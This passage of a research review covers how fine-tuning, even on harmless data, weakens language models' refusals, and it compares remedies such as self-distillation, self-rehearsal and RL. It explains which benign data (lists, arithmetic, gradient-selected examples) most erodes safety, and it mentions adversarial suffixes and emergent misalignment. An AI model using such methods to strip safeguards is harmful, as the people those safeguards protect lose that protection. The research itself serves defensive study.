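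The chat template made the safety loss worse in every case. Distilling from a teacher gave little protection. With the chat template, ordinary SFT took Gemma to 53.2% and Qwen to 41.7% on SORRY-Bench, almost the same as distillation. For Llama on HarmBench, distillation was clearly worse than SFT, at 39.8% compared with 22.5%.

Budathoki and colleagues then gave the teacher and student different templates. They conclude that the student's template is the main cause of the damage, but in their results the combination seems to matter more. Gemma's SORRY-Bench rate reached 51.4% when both models used the chat template, but only 18.3% when the student used it and the teacher didn't. This is puzzling because the student was still training on Dolly's answers in the chat template, and SFT on those answers alone had done great damage. The mismatched teacher seems to have limited the damage, but the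 team did not establish why.

Training in plain text also preserved less safety than the table shows. When tested in plain text, the students trained that way answered more harmful requests on SORRY-Bench than the original models did, with the rate rising from 19.9% to 41.0% for Gemma and from 35.2% to 50.6% for Llama. Some of this loss was tied to the training format and did not appear in tests with the chat template. The same students also gained less in the chat format. Gemma's answers came only slightly closer to the reference answers, while the copy trained with the chat template improved much more.

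The internal measurements need the same caution, because Budathoki and colleagues took them in the chat format, where the plain-text students had changed least. They measured the direction in each student's activations that largely governs refusal, before and after distillation. The cosine similarity between the two measurements, which would be 1 if the direction had not moved, was at least 0.97 after plain-text training but between 0.53 and 0.75 after training with the chat template.

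*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) may help explain why the markers matter. It reports that harmful content is much easier to detect in a model's internal states at the markers that open the assistant's turn than at the words the model has just generated. If a model's refusals depend on those markers, training on thousands of harmless answers that follow them could weaken the link. Neither paper tests that explanation. When Budathoki and colleagues removed different markers during testing, no single one accounted for the loss of safety.

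### Why harmless examples do damage

#### The first words of a reply

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response. Responses in harmless training examples nearly always begin by helping, so fine-tuning on them could replace an opening "I cannot" with "Sure" without changing anything else the model knows about harm.

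If this is right, protecting the opening tokens should protect the refusals. Constrained SFT is designed to protect those tokens, and Wang and colleagues retested it on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with harmful examples making up a tenth of the data. Ordinary SFT raised the HarmBench attack success rate from 7% to about 95% on all three tasks they tried. Constrained SFT limited the rate to 45.5% on news classification and film-review sentiment, but the rate still reached 80% on arithmetic problems. It also failed to improve the model's arithmetic accuracy, which ordinary SFT raised from 57% to 82%. The opening tokens evidently matter, but protecting them was not enough when the data included harmful answers.

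Wang and colleagues looked for important tokens anywhere in the response. They had an aligned model answer harmful prompts $x$, and compared the probability it gave to each possible token $v$ at each position with the probability from its base version:

$$d(v) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,p_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) - p_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})\,\big]$$

The average covers all prompts and all positions $t$ in the aligned model's answers. The researchers call the 50 highest-scoring tokens safety tokens. The top ten include "I", "cannot", "but" and a comma.

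The team then altered the probabilities of these tokens while Qwen2.5-7B answered harmful prompts. Raising the probabilities cut the attack success rate from 33.5% to 0.5%, while blocking the tokens increased it to 41.5%. The same changes to 50 random tokens left the rate at 34% or 35%.

Raising the probability of "I" and "cannot" nearly writes the refusal for the model, and it might also make the model refuse harmless requests. Blocking tokens is a more informative test. With all 50 blocked, the rate rose by only eight points, so most of the model's safe answers did not depend on them. Wang and colleagues also found that the probability of safety tokens fell during harmful fine-tuning as the model became less safe. This doesn't explain the loss of safety, because any model that refuses less often will also write "cannot" less often.

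Their own method, PACT, penalises changes to the safety tokens' probabilities. In the arithmetic experiment, it held the HarmBench rate to 29.5% with an accuracy of 81%, far better than Constrained SFT on both measures. The choice of tokens may not be the main reason, since in the news-sorting experiment, penalising changes to only the safety tokens rather than every token lowered the rate only from 73% to 69%. Giving more weight to the most important tokens lowered it to 51.5%. The largest improvement, to 10.5%, came when the frozen reference model also made predictions without seeing the prompt, so that a harmful prompt could not distort them.

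Safety training can reach deeper than the opening tokens of a response. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged form of preference training suppressed unsafe text at token positions 20 to 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO did. Models trained this way better resisted attacks that bypass the opening tokens. These results don't establish whether deeper safety also survives later fine-tuning.

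#### Lists and arithmetic

Some harmless examples do much more damage than others. He and colleagues set out to find them by comparing gradients. Suppose a model takes one small training step on an example $z$, with learning rate $\eta$. The loss $\ell$ on another example $z'$ then falls by approximately

$$\ell(z';\theta) - \ell(z';\theta') \approx \eta\,\big\langle \nabla\ell(z;\theta),\, \nabla\ell(z';\theta)\big\rangle$$

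where $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the weights before and after the step. If $z$ is a recipe and $z'$ is a harmful answer, a positive value means that learning the recipe also makes the harmful answer more probable. He and colleagues scored each harmless example by how closely its gradient matched the average gradient of ten harmful answers, minus how closely it matched the average for safe replies to the same requests. They used only the first ten tokens of each response, because these gave the most informative gradients.

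They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on different sets of 100 examples, with these average results over five runs.

| 100 training examples | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Random, from Alpaca | 13.0% |
| The same random examples, with responses rewritten as lists | 55.5% |
| Random requests for lists, from Alpaca | 39.4% |
| Random arithmetic and conversion questions, from Alpaca | 56.3% |
| Harmless examples with the highest gradient scores, from Alpaca | 66.5% |
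| Harmless examples with the lowest gradient scores, from Alpaca | 3.8% |
| Openly harmful examples | 65.8% |

Fine-tuning on the 100 highest-scoring harmless examples, almost half of which were requests for lists, did as much damage as fine-tuning on 100 openly harmful ones. The rewriting experiment is the best evidence that format itself does harm, because it changed only the layout of the responses and kept the questions the same. A numbered list also changes how the reply begins, so this result fits the explanation based on first tokens. He and colleagues suggest that training may move the model from "I'm sorry, but" to "1. The first step is".

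Similar gradients don't fully explain the loss of safety. Lists had an average similarity of 0.05 to the harmful examples and problems from the GSM8K arithmetic set only 0.01, yet 100 random GSM8K problems raised the attack success rate to 41%, about as much as the lists did. When the score left out the comparison to safe replies, the Dolly examples it ranked as least like harmful data did far more damage than those it ranked as most like it.

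The danger depends on both the data and the model. Examples that He and colleagues selected with Llama-2-7B-Chat also weakened the safety of Llama-3-8B. The attack success rate was 57% after fine-tuning on these examples, compared with 26% for random ones. For Gemma-7B the difference was smaller, 49% compared with 34%.

#### General forgetting

A simpler explanation is that a model forgets to refuse, as it forgets other behaviors, when it learns something else. The effects of the learning rate and batch size fit this explanation, since both change how far the weights move. The self-answer control also fits if the model's own answers moved the weights less. Other research uses KL divergence from the original model to predict how much a model will forget.

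But a model can stop refusing harmful requests while keeping its other abilities. After He and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 random GSM8K problems, its accuracy on new ones rose from 18.4% to 21.0%, while the attack success rate rose from 0% to 41%. With their usual settings, that training takes about 25 weight updates. So little training seems unlikely to have erased what the model knew about harm. It could more easily have changed which kind of reply the model starts to write.

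The loss of safety that accompanies the new skill is not fixed either. When the team instead used the 100 GSM8K problems least similar to harmful data, accuracy reached 19.2% and the attack success rate was 19.4%. The accuracy scores are close enough that the choice of problems seems to have had little effect on accuracy, though the attack success rate still varied widely between runs.

These explanations overlap. General forgetting explains why larger changes to the weights tend to do more damage, but not why turning an answer into a list does so much damage. The effect on opening tokens explains the damage from lists well, and it may explain why training on news labels did no harm. It explains less well the changes in internal activations that Budathoki and colleagues found, or the refusals that Qwen could still write without the safety tokens.

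### Narrow training with broad effects

In emergent misalignment, training on narrow data changes a model's behaviour far outside the subject of that data. Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model trained to write insecure code also gave misaligned answers to many unrelated questions, as Fraser and colleagues recount. This differs from the safety loss caused by training on arithmetic or lists, because insecure code is itself harmful. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that some questions drew much worse answers than others, and that the model's activations on a question before the narrow training helped predict how well aligned its later answer would be. Training shifted activations on the training prompts and the test questions in partly the same directions.

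### Models trained to reason

Many developers now train models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) found higher rates of unsafe answers in several comparisons, even though reasoning gives a model more opportunity to notice that a request is harmful. None of the comparisons isolates the effect of reasoning training.

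The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison is between Qwen2.5-3B and VibeThinker-3B, a reasoning model built on it. Latif and colleagues gave both models 200 harmful prompts and sampled eight responses to each. Claude Opus 4.8 judged 10.5% of Qwen's responses unsafe and 15.4% of VibeThinker's. It assessed the visible reasoning along with the final answer, because a model can work out harmful instructions in its reasoning and then refuse to repeat them. VibeThinker's developers combined many training techniques, so the increase could come from any of them.

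OLMo 3 is an open model family whose developers released checkpoints from each stage of training. One branch of training produces an ordinary assistant called Instruct, and another produces a reasoning model called Think. On SORRY-Bench, the share of unsafe answers fell from 39.0% in the shared base model to 3.0% in Instruct and 8.9% in Think after SFT. The two branches used different data, which alone could explain the gap between them.

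Later stages sometimes weakened the safety gained from SFT. On AILuminate, another safety test, Instruct gave unsafe answers to 4.8% of prompts after SFT and to 9.8% after DPO and reinforcement learning.

Latif and colleagues also tested Qwen3 at four sizes with its thinking mode on and off. Thinking raised the share of unsafe final answers at every size. The share rose from 31.7% to 40.8% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, but only from 18.3% to 20.0% in the 8-billion-parameter model, where the difference was not statistically significant. Forgetting does not explain the increase, because the weights were identical in both modes. A comparison before and after fine-tuning therefore has to keep the thinking mode the same.

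Latif and colleagues recovered some of VibeThinker's lost safety using only 30 training prompts, half harmful and half harmless. They rewarded safe and helpful responses and penalised movement away from the starting weights. The rate of unsafe responses fell from 15.4% to 9.9%, while accuracy on 200 mathematics problems fell only from 93.0% to 92.5%. They trained one model with one seed, and the same Claude model supplied both the training rewards and the final judgments. Still, 30 prompts could hardly have taught VibeThinker what counts as harmful from scratch, so it probably still had much of that knowledge but had stopped acting on it reliably.

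## Rewriting the data in the model's own words

When Fraser and colleagues trained a model on its own answers, it lost far less safety than when they trained it on the dataset's original answers. But a model's unaided answers contain little that it could not already write, so training on them is a poor way to teach it anything new. Rewriting is a compromise in which the model is given a good answer and writes its own version.

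### From reference answer to training response

In *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a procedure called self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT). They suspected that a model forgets because the training responses differ from what it would have written, and that having the model rewrite them would narrow the gap.

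The original model receives an instruction together with the dataset's reference answer, and a request to write its own response using the reference as a guide. A simple check then decides whether to keep the rewrite. For arithmetic, a program compares the final answer in the rewrite with the one in the reference. If they differ, the reference goes into the training set instead. Ordinary SFT then runs on the result. With $x$ for the instruction, $y$ for the reference and $\tilde y$ for the rewrite,

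$$\tilde y \sim p_{\text{orig}}(\,\cdot \mid x, y), \qquad y' = \begin{cases}\tilde y & \text{if the final answers match}\\ y & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}, \qquad L = -\log p_\theta(y' \mid x)$$

The model sees the reference while rewriting but not during training, so it has to learn to produce the answer unaided.

In one GSM8K problem, Lisa, Jack and Tommy earn $60 washing cars. Lisa earns half of it, Tommy earns half as much as Lisa, and the question is how much more Lisa earns than Tommy. The reference has three short lines of working ($30 for Lisa, $15 for Tommy, a difference of $15) and then gives the answer, 15. Llama 2's rewrite starts with a line introducing the response, gives the same calculations in two sentences and ends with "Therefore, the answer is 15." The program finds 15 in both, so the rewrite becomes the training response. If the rewrite had ended with 30, the training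 response would have been the unchanged reference.

Other rewrites change more, such as one that turned a one-sentence answer naming three types of machine learning into a numbered list explaining each. Rewriting does not correct the reference, though. One reference wrongly classified Tennessee as a city, and the rewrite repeated the error. A rewritten explanation of Python introduced new mistakes, such as a claim that `a[-2]` returns the last two elements of a list, when it returns only the second-to-last. Comparing final answers can't catch an error like that, because an open-ended explanation has no final answer.

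*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) uses the abbreviation SDFT for a different, on-policy method. During training, the target model writes answers without seeing a demonstration and learns from a teacher copy of itself that has the demonstration in its prompt. In Yang and colleagues' method, the original model generates all the rewrites before training starts. Here, SDFT means the rewriting method.

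### What rewriting preserved in Llama 2

Most of the SDFT experiments used Llama-2-7b-chat, which Meta released in 2023. The model is long out of date, but the experiments compare training on reference answers with training on rewrites under nearly identical settings. Yang and colleagues trained a small set of added weights. For most of the larger datasets, they used 2,000 examples and trained for two epochs, while for GSM8K they used the whole training set and trained for five epochs.

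Rewriting did not prevent the model from learning the task. These are its scores, in percent, on the task that each dataset teaches.

| Training data | Before training | After reference answers | After rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 29.4 | 31.9 | 34.4 |
| OpenFunctions (calls to software tools) | 19.6 | 34.8 | 36.6 |
| MagiCoder (programming) | 13.4 | 18.9 | 18.3 |

Rewriting did not improve the programming result, though the difference was only one of the test's 164 problems. On other tasks, the benefit varied. Training on the OpenFunctions references cut arithmetic accuracy from 29.4% to 21.5%, while training on the rewrites left it at 29.1%. Training on GSM8K reduced the tool-use score to 17.9% with either kind of answer. Training on MagiCoder reduced it to 3.6% with the references and 8.0% with the rewrites, so most of the loss remained.

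The team measured safety with the harmful instructions in AdvBench, both as written and with adversarial suffixes, which are strings of text added to make a model comply. Before fine-tuning, Llama 2 gave safe responses to 99.81% of the plain instructions and 88.85% of those with suffixes.

| Training data | Plain requests, references | Plain requests, rewrites | With suffixes, references | With suffixes, rewrites |
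|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82.12 | 87.12 | 54.81 | 65.58 |
| OpenFunctions | 98.27 | 99.23 | 87.31 | 94.42 |
| MagiCoder | 96.73 | 97.88 | 83.65 | 88.65 |
| Alpaca | 86.54 | 96.15 | 52.69 | 86.15 |
| Dolly | 81.73 | 96.35 | 26.54 | 72.69 |
| LIMA | 81.35 | 94.42 | 58.08 | 78.08 |
| OpenHermes | 91.54 | 95.96 | 61.54 | 87.50 |

(The Dolly figures for rewrites seem to come from two wordings of the rewriting prompt. The wording that gave 72.69% with suffixes gave 97.31% on plain requests.)

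Rewriting helped in every row, but it rarely prevented all of the safety loss. On plain requests, the model lost 17.7 points of safety after training on the GSM8K references and 12.7 after training on the rewrites. When the model was trained on Dolly and tested with adversarial suffixes, rewriting reduced the loss from 62 points to 16.

Rewriting may have protected alignment less on GSM8K because there was little mismatch to remove. The rewritten car-washing answer, for example, is almost the same as its reference. Training on GSM8K also went through roughly ten times as many examples, counting repeats, as training on Dolly, which may also have contributed.

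#### How far to trust the safety scores

All these scores rely on keyword matching, which checks a response for typical refusal phrases. A response that apologises and then gives dangerous instructions can pass as safe, and a refusal in unusual words can count as harmful. This could favour rewriting, because a model trained on its own phrasing is more likely to keep its usual way of refusing.

Gupta, Nandwani and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Self-Rehearsal*, give some idea of how large the error can be. They first tried phrase rules to detect when a model had declined to answer a question from a document. On 175 hand-labelled responses, the rules were right 86.6% of the time and a language-model judge was right 96% of the time. An error rate of about 13%, like that of the phrase rules, would be as large as many of the differences on plain requests in the table, but it would not easily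 account for a 46-point difference on Dolly with suffixes.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only AdvBench and a fixed set of suffixes. They also did not test for false refusals, although the helpfulness scores make it unlikely that rewriting worked by making the models refuse everything. On AlpacaEval, Llama 2's win rate against an older OpenAI model was 66.0% before fine-tuning, 23.4% after training on the GSM8K references, and 66.7% after training on the rewrites. Scores on general knowledge tests hardly changed in either case, so the terse references seem to have changed how the model answered much more than what it knew.

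#### Other models and mixed data

The pattern held when the team trained all of Llama 2's weights on GSM8K. Safety on requests with suffixes fell to 37.3% after training on the reference answers and to 63.5% after training on the rewrites. The larger Llama-2-13b-chat lost less safety. On plain requests, it ended at 94.4% with the reference answers and 97.3% with the rewrites.

The newest model tested was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, from 2024. Fine-tuning on OpenFunctions raised its tool-use score only slightly, from 41.1% to 42.9% with the references and to 43.8% with the rewrites. But its rate of safe responses to plain requests fell from 95.6% to 88.9% with the references and to 92.1% with the rewrites.

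Yang and colleagues also mixed references and rewrites in different proportions. As the share of rewrites rose, the weights changed less and the model kept more of its arithmetic ability, safety and helpfulness. Its replies to AdvBench also stayed closer to the original model's, which they took as evidence that a smaller shift in distribution causes less forgetting. But the original model refused almost all of those requests, so any model that stops refusing them will give very different replies. The change in the weights is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the AdvBench replies.

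### Keeping answers that are already good enough

A model that already answers a question well may not need to train on the reference answer. In selective self-rehearsal, Gupta and colleagues have the original model answer each training question unaided, and a judge, such as a stronger language model, checks whether the answer is as good as the reference. They train on the model's answer if it is, and on the reference otherwise.

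One question, about a document on New York's rules, was whether a driver needs insurance to register a car. The reference answer and the answer from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 were both yes, for the same reason. But the model's log-probability was −2.4 for its own answer and −109.9 for the reference. At those probabilities, the model would generate its own answer word for word about once in 11 attempts, and the reference about once in $10^{48}$.

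Gupta and colleagues trained Mistral to answer from a supplied document and to say when the document did not contain the answer. Before this training, Mistral already answered well when the information was there, but it often made up an answer when it wasn't. On MultiDoc2Dial, a set of conversations about documents, its accuracy in telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones rose from 63.5% to 86.0% with ordinary SFT and to 83.4% with self-rehearsal. The model therefore learned slightly less from self-rehearsal on this dataset, but on Natural Questions self-rehearsal did one point better than SFT.

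Self-rehearsal also caused much less forgetting. Across four general benchmarks, scores fell by an average of 16.7% of their original value after SFT on MultiDoc2Dial, and by 2.3% after self-rehearsal. The largest falls after SFT were 31.0% in arithmetic and 25.3% on TruthfulQA, compared with 5.8% and 2.5% after self-rehearsal.

Two test questions illustrate how the references taught the new behaviour while the model's own answers helped preserve the old. When a document did not say who first sang "Smoke Gets in Your Eyes", the SFT and self-rehearsal models both declined to answer, in the same words. When asked for the county where a politician was born, the self-rehearsal model gave the original model's correct answer word for word, while the SFT model named only the town.

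Gupta and colleagues did not test harmful requests. Declining because a document lacks the answer is a different skill from declining because a request is dangerous, so the results provide little evidence about safety. In *Selective Self-to-Supervised Fine-Tuning for Generalization in Large Language Models*, Gupta, Nandwani and colleagues (2025) describe a later version in which the training response can be a paraphrase of the reference when the model's own answer is wrong. They tested it on mathematics, Python and reading comprehension, and report better results than SFT both on the tasks taught and in generalisation.

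### Choosing among several models' answers

Public datasets often reuse the same instructions with answers from different models. GRAPE, the method in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (Zhang, Dai and Peng, 2025), computes the probability of each of these candidate answers under the target model and keeps the most probable one for ordinary SFT. PoFT instead gives a response less weight when its probability under the target model is higher.

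The best-controlled test used 350,400 instructions from the open datasets behind two model families, Tulu 3 and OLMo 2. The instructions and the number of responses stayed the same, and only the choice of response changed. These are average scores across tests of instruction following, reasoning, knowledge, mathematics and programming.

| Target model | Least probable answer | Random answer | Most probable answer (GRAPE) |
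|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.8 | 32.8 | 35.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5 | 28.1 | 31.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.6 | 46.1 | 48.6 |

(The paper's label for the lowest scores is confusing, but they appear to belong to the least probable answers.)

Fit also mattered more than the teacher's strength. In a separate experiment on mathematics and programming, Zhang and colleagues collected answers from six larger models and kept the valid ones. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 41.5 after training on the answers GRAPE selected, compared with 38.8 after training only on answers from Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, the strongest of the six. For Qwen2.5-7B, the averages were 56.7 and 42.9.

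Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, had already questioned the habit of choosing the strongest model as the teacher. They collected answers from 20 models, fine-tuned five small base models on them and measured win rates on two chat benchmarks. Google's Gemma-2-9b-it usually produced better students than the larger Gemma-2-27b-it, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct was a better teacher than the 405B version. The best teacher for the Gemma 2 2B base model was its own instruction-tuned version. One student averaged 5.7 when trained on GPT-4's answers and 14.9 when trained on Gemma-2-9b-it's, though Xu and colleagues suspect that the judges scored the GPT-4-trained student lower because its answers were shorter.

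They explain these results by compatibility, which they measure by the student's average loss $L$ on the teacher's answers. Fit alone is not enough, since a teacher that gave simple, poor answers could fit a student very well. Their compatibility-adjusted reward therefore combines $L$ with an average quality score $r$ from a reward model, a model trained to rate answers:

$$\mathrm{CAR} = \frac{r}{1 + \beta L}$$

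They set $\beta$ to 3. A teacher with a quality score of 10 and a loss of 0.5 gets 4.0, and one with a quality score of 9 and a loss of 0.3 gets 4.7, so the teacher with the slightly worse answers ranks higher.

The team ranked the teachers by several measures and calculated each ranking's correlation with the students' actual results, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Perplexity under the student's base model, a measure of fit, had an average rank correlation of only 0.43. The best reward model averaged 0.87 without information about fit, and combining it with the loss raised this only to 0.89. So the evidence for fit is much stronger in GRAPE's comparison of answers to the same prompt than in this comparison of teachers.

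These studies don't show whether training on well-fitting answers preserves a model's refusals. Xu and colleagues measured only helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues tested on TruthfulQA, where models trained on answers selected by GRAPE scored one to two points higher than models trained on randomly selected ones, but they didn't test harmful requests. Both teams also trained mainly base models, which had no safety training for fine-tuning to weaken.

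### What the model does not know

A model cannot write correct answers to questions about things it doesn't know. In selective self-rehearsal, the judge rejects such attempts and the reference answers replace them, so the model learns the new knowledge from wording that isn't its own. Suppose that, of ten answers, nine come from the model and one is a reference, with log-probabilities like those for the insurance question. The reference would account for 84% of the total loss at the start of training, so most of the early changes to the weights would come from the examples that the method could not replace.

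Rewriting handles this better, because the model can restate a fact from the reference that it did not know. The fact is still improbable without the reference in the prompt, but the words around it can be probable. For example, a 20-token answer might have one token that carries a new fact and has a probability of 0.01. If the other 19 each have a probability of 0.3 in the reference's wording, the fact contributes about 17% of the loss. If rewriting raises those 19 to 0.9, the average loss per token falls from 1.37 to 0.33 and the fact contributes 70% of what remains, so training can concentrate on the fact. When a rewrite fails the check, though, the model trains on the reference in its original, unfamiliar wording.

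Text from the model itself can also fit the model too closely to be useful for training. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a model, sampled new solutions from it and trained a fresh copy of the same base model on them. Llama-3.1-8B trained this way averaged 29.4 on mathematics and programming, compared with 36.8 after training on the original dataset. They attribute the lower score to a loss of variety in the solutions, and this is why GRAPE chooses among other models' answers.

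#### Newer tests of rewriting

In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) tested Yang and colleagues' rewriting on newer models and compared it with two alternatives. The first was to sample up to 32 unaided answers from the model and keep only the correct ones. The second, selective token masking, keeps the reference answer but excludes from the loss every token with a perplexity above 2.5 (a probability below 0.4). The masking removed between a fifth and a quarter of the tokens.

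Each cell gives the percentage change in the score on the task taught, followed by the average change on other tasks.

| Model and training task | References | Rewrites | Model's own correct answers | References with masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, programming | −2.2 / −34.7 | −9.6 / −5.3 | +1.6 / +3.1 | +3.2 / −0.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, mathematics | −17.8 / −14.1 | +4.8 / −1.1 | +9.6 / +0.3 | +6.4 / −0.3 |
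| Gemma 2 2B, programming | −21.8 / −38.2 | −4.7 / −3.2 | +5.7 / −8.1 | 0.0 / +0.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, mathematics | −22.8 / −36.7 | −28.8 / −14.1 | +9.1 / −1.7 | +7.8 / −2.9 |

Rewriting again reduced forgetting in every case, but in three of the four it left the model worse at the task it was supposed to learn. Wu and colleagues removed rewrites with wrong final answers but did not check the working, and they describe the method as prone to invented content. The mathematics rewrites had an average perplexity of 2.11 under Llama 3, not far below the references' 2.45, while the model's own correct answers averaged 1.34. Rewrites are evidently not always close to what the model would have written unaided.

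The references also made both models worse at both tasks, so the models were not learning much from them. Any method that changes the model less will look good here. The results therefore show how to avoid damage more clearly than how to teach something difficult.

Masking achieved most of the benefit without any self-generated text, which suggests that who wrote the text matters less than how many improbable tokens it contains. Preparing the data for masking also took under ten minutes of computing, compared with about half an hour for rewriting and from 12 hours to more than two days for sampling correct answers. But in the invented 20-token answer, masking would remove the one token that carries the new fact, so the method suits tasks that the model can mostly do already.

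Wu and colleagues mainly studied abilities and tested safety only in a supplementary experiment on a few models. Erichson and Dong (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, found that fresh responses generated during training gave a better balance between safety and reasoning than fixed self-generated text did. But in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026), SFT on a fixed set of the model's own safe answers did not make it comply with more harmful requests, though repeated self-distillation did.

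## Why distance from the original model predicts what is lost

Rewriting, self-rehearsal and token masking all make the training targets more probable under the original model, and all reduce forgetting. A common explanation is that a model forgets more the further training moves its output distribution from the original, a distance that KL divergence can measure. This explanation fits much of the evidence, but not what seems to be the simplest case, in which a model trains on a fixed set of its own answers.

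### Covering the data or staying nearby

SFT lowers the forward KL divergence, which is large when the source of the data often writes something that the target model gives little probability. To lower it, the model must spread its probability over everything in the data, which leaves less for other outputs. Researchers call this behaviour mode-covering, where a mode is a cluster of likely outputs.

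RL often pursues the same goal as DPO, a high reward $r$ with a KL penalty weighted by $\beta$. The best possible model for that goal, $p^*$, multiplies the original model's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales them. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen and colleagues use this to rewrite the RL objective as

$$J(\theta) = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p^*) + \beta\log Z$$

where $Z$ is the rescaling constant, which training cannot change. Raising $J$ therefore means lowering the reverse KL. This divergence averages over the target model's own outputs, so it is large only if the model often writes things that are improbable under $p^*$. The model doesn't have to cover every good answer. It can concentrate on good answers close to those it already gives, which is called mode-seeking.

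Suppose a question has three possible answers, of which A and B are correct and C is wrong. The original model gives A a probability of 0.3, B 0.1 and C 0.6. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a $\beta$ of 0.5, $p^*$ gives A about 0.62, B 0.21 and C 0.17, so A is still three times as probable as B. If the model instead trains on answers from a teacher that always writes B, SFT moves it towards B, even though A is also correct and was more probable under the original model.

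### A simulation with bell curves

Conventional wisdom favoured forward KL for avoiding forgetting, because a model that spreads out to cover new data should leave some probability on its old outputs. Chen and colleagues tested this idea with bell curves on a number line. Their ideal distribution put three quarters of the probability in an old mode centred on −3, which represented prior knowledge, and one quarter in a new mode centred on 3.5, which represented the new task. They measured how much the model's curve overlapped each mode, and compared how much overlap with the old mode was lost by the time overlap with the new mode had risen by 0.9.

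When the model was a single bell curve that started near the old mode, it could not cover both modes at once. Forward KL stretched the curve towards the new mode and lost 0.64 of the overlap with the old one. Reverse KL moved the curve more completely to the new mode and lost 0.70, consistent with the conventional wisdom that reverse KL loses more.

The result reversed when the model had two curves, a large one near the old mode and a small one centred on 0.5. Forward KL, which used samples only from the new mode, moved probability from the large curve to the new mode and lost 0.12 of the old overlap. Reverse KL moved the small curve to the new mode and left the large one almost unchanged.

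A language model can produce many kinds of output, so the version with two curves is probably the better analogy. But it fits only if the model already has a curve close to the new task. When Chen and colleagues increased the distance between the small curve and the new mode from 3 units to between 4 and 6, training with reverse KL began to cause forgetting too. RL may therefore prevent less forgetting when the new task is far from anything the model already does.

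### An aligned model's answers compared with RL

For their main experiments, Chen and colleagues trained instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each model learned one of three tasks: following precise instructions (IFEval), answering general knowledge questions (MMLU), or solving Countdown puzzles, which ask for an equation that reaches a target number. For ordinary SFT, they used correct answers from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. For RL, they used GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each prompt and scores them relative to one another. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

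They measured forgetting on the other two tasks, the MATH benchmark, and two safety datasets (WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest). Each cell gives the gain on the taught task and then the average drop on the other tests, in percentage points. A negative drop is an improvement.

| Model and task | SFT on the 70B model's answers | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
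| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, IFEval | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

On IFEval, SFT improved both models more than GRPO did, so its larger drop may be partly due to its larger gain. That can't explain Countdown, where GRPO gained more than twice as much as SFT and caused no average drop. Sharing a family with the student evidently doesn't make a teacher's answers safe to train on, since the 70B teacher is from the Llama family and Llama still forgot more than Qwen on all three tasks.

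REINFORCE is an older RL algorithm without GRPO's relative scoring. Models trained with it learned less in every case but usually forgot just as little, so the relative scoring seems to help learning more than retention. Removing the explicit KL penalty from GRPO also made little difference, except in the Llama models trained on IFEval. Chen and colleagues conclude that the protection against forgetting comes mainly from training on the current model's own samples.

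SFT damaged ordinary conversation even more. Llama-3.1-8B's win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval was 41.6% before training. It fell to 23.5% after SFT on IFEval, 11.6% after MMLU and 0.0% after Countdown, a number-puzzle task. After RL on the same tasks, it stayed between 41.2% and 43.1%.

#### The missing safety scores

Chen and colleagues report only the average drop across all five tests, without separate scores for the two safety datasets. GRPO's average drop of 3.4 points on IFEval could mean that both safety scores fell by 8.5 points and the other three scores did not change.

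For SFT on IFEval, the five drops add up to 139 points. If neither safety score had fallen, the other three scores would have had to fall by an average of 46 points. Llama-3.1-8B therefore probably became less safe after SFT, but the average doesn't show by how much, or whether RL prevented the loss.

#### Answers sampled once or every epoch

Self-SFT, which trains a model on its initial version's correct answers, also caused marked forgetting. When its gain was similar to RL's, it lost much more on other tests than RL did. It also did not always cause less forgetting than training on an outside teacher's answers. After IFEval training, Llama-3.2-1B lost 6.9 points with its own answers and 26.2 with the 70B model's. After MMLU training, it lost more with its own answers (34.6 points) than with the 70B model's (28.9).

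Chen and colleagues got better results when the model wrote new answers at the start of each epoch. They tested this on IFEval and MMLU with Qwen2.5 at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The models matched or exceeded the accuracy of those trained with SFT on the 70B model's answers, with little or no forgetting. SFT on answers saved from throughout an RL run caused only slightly more forgetting than RL. A developer may therefore get most of RL's protection against forgetting from ordinary SFT if the answers are updated as the model changes.

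### A prediction from the new task alone

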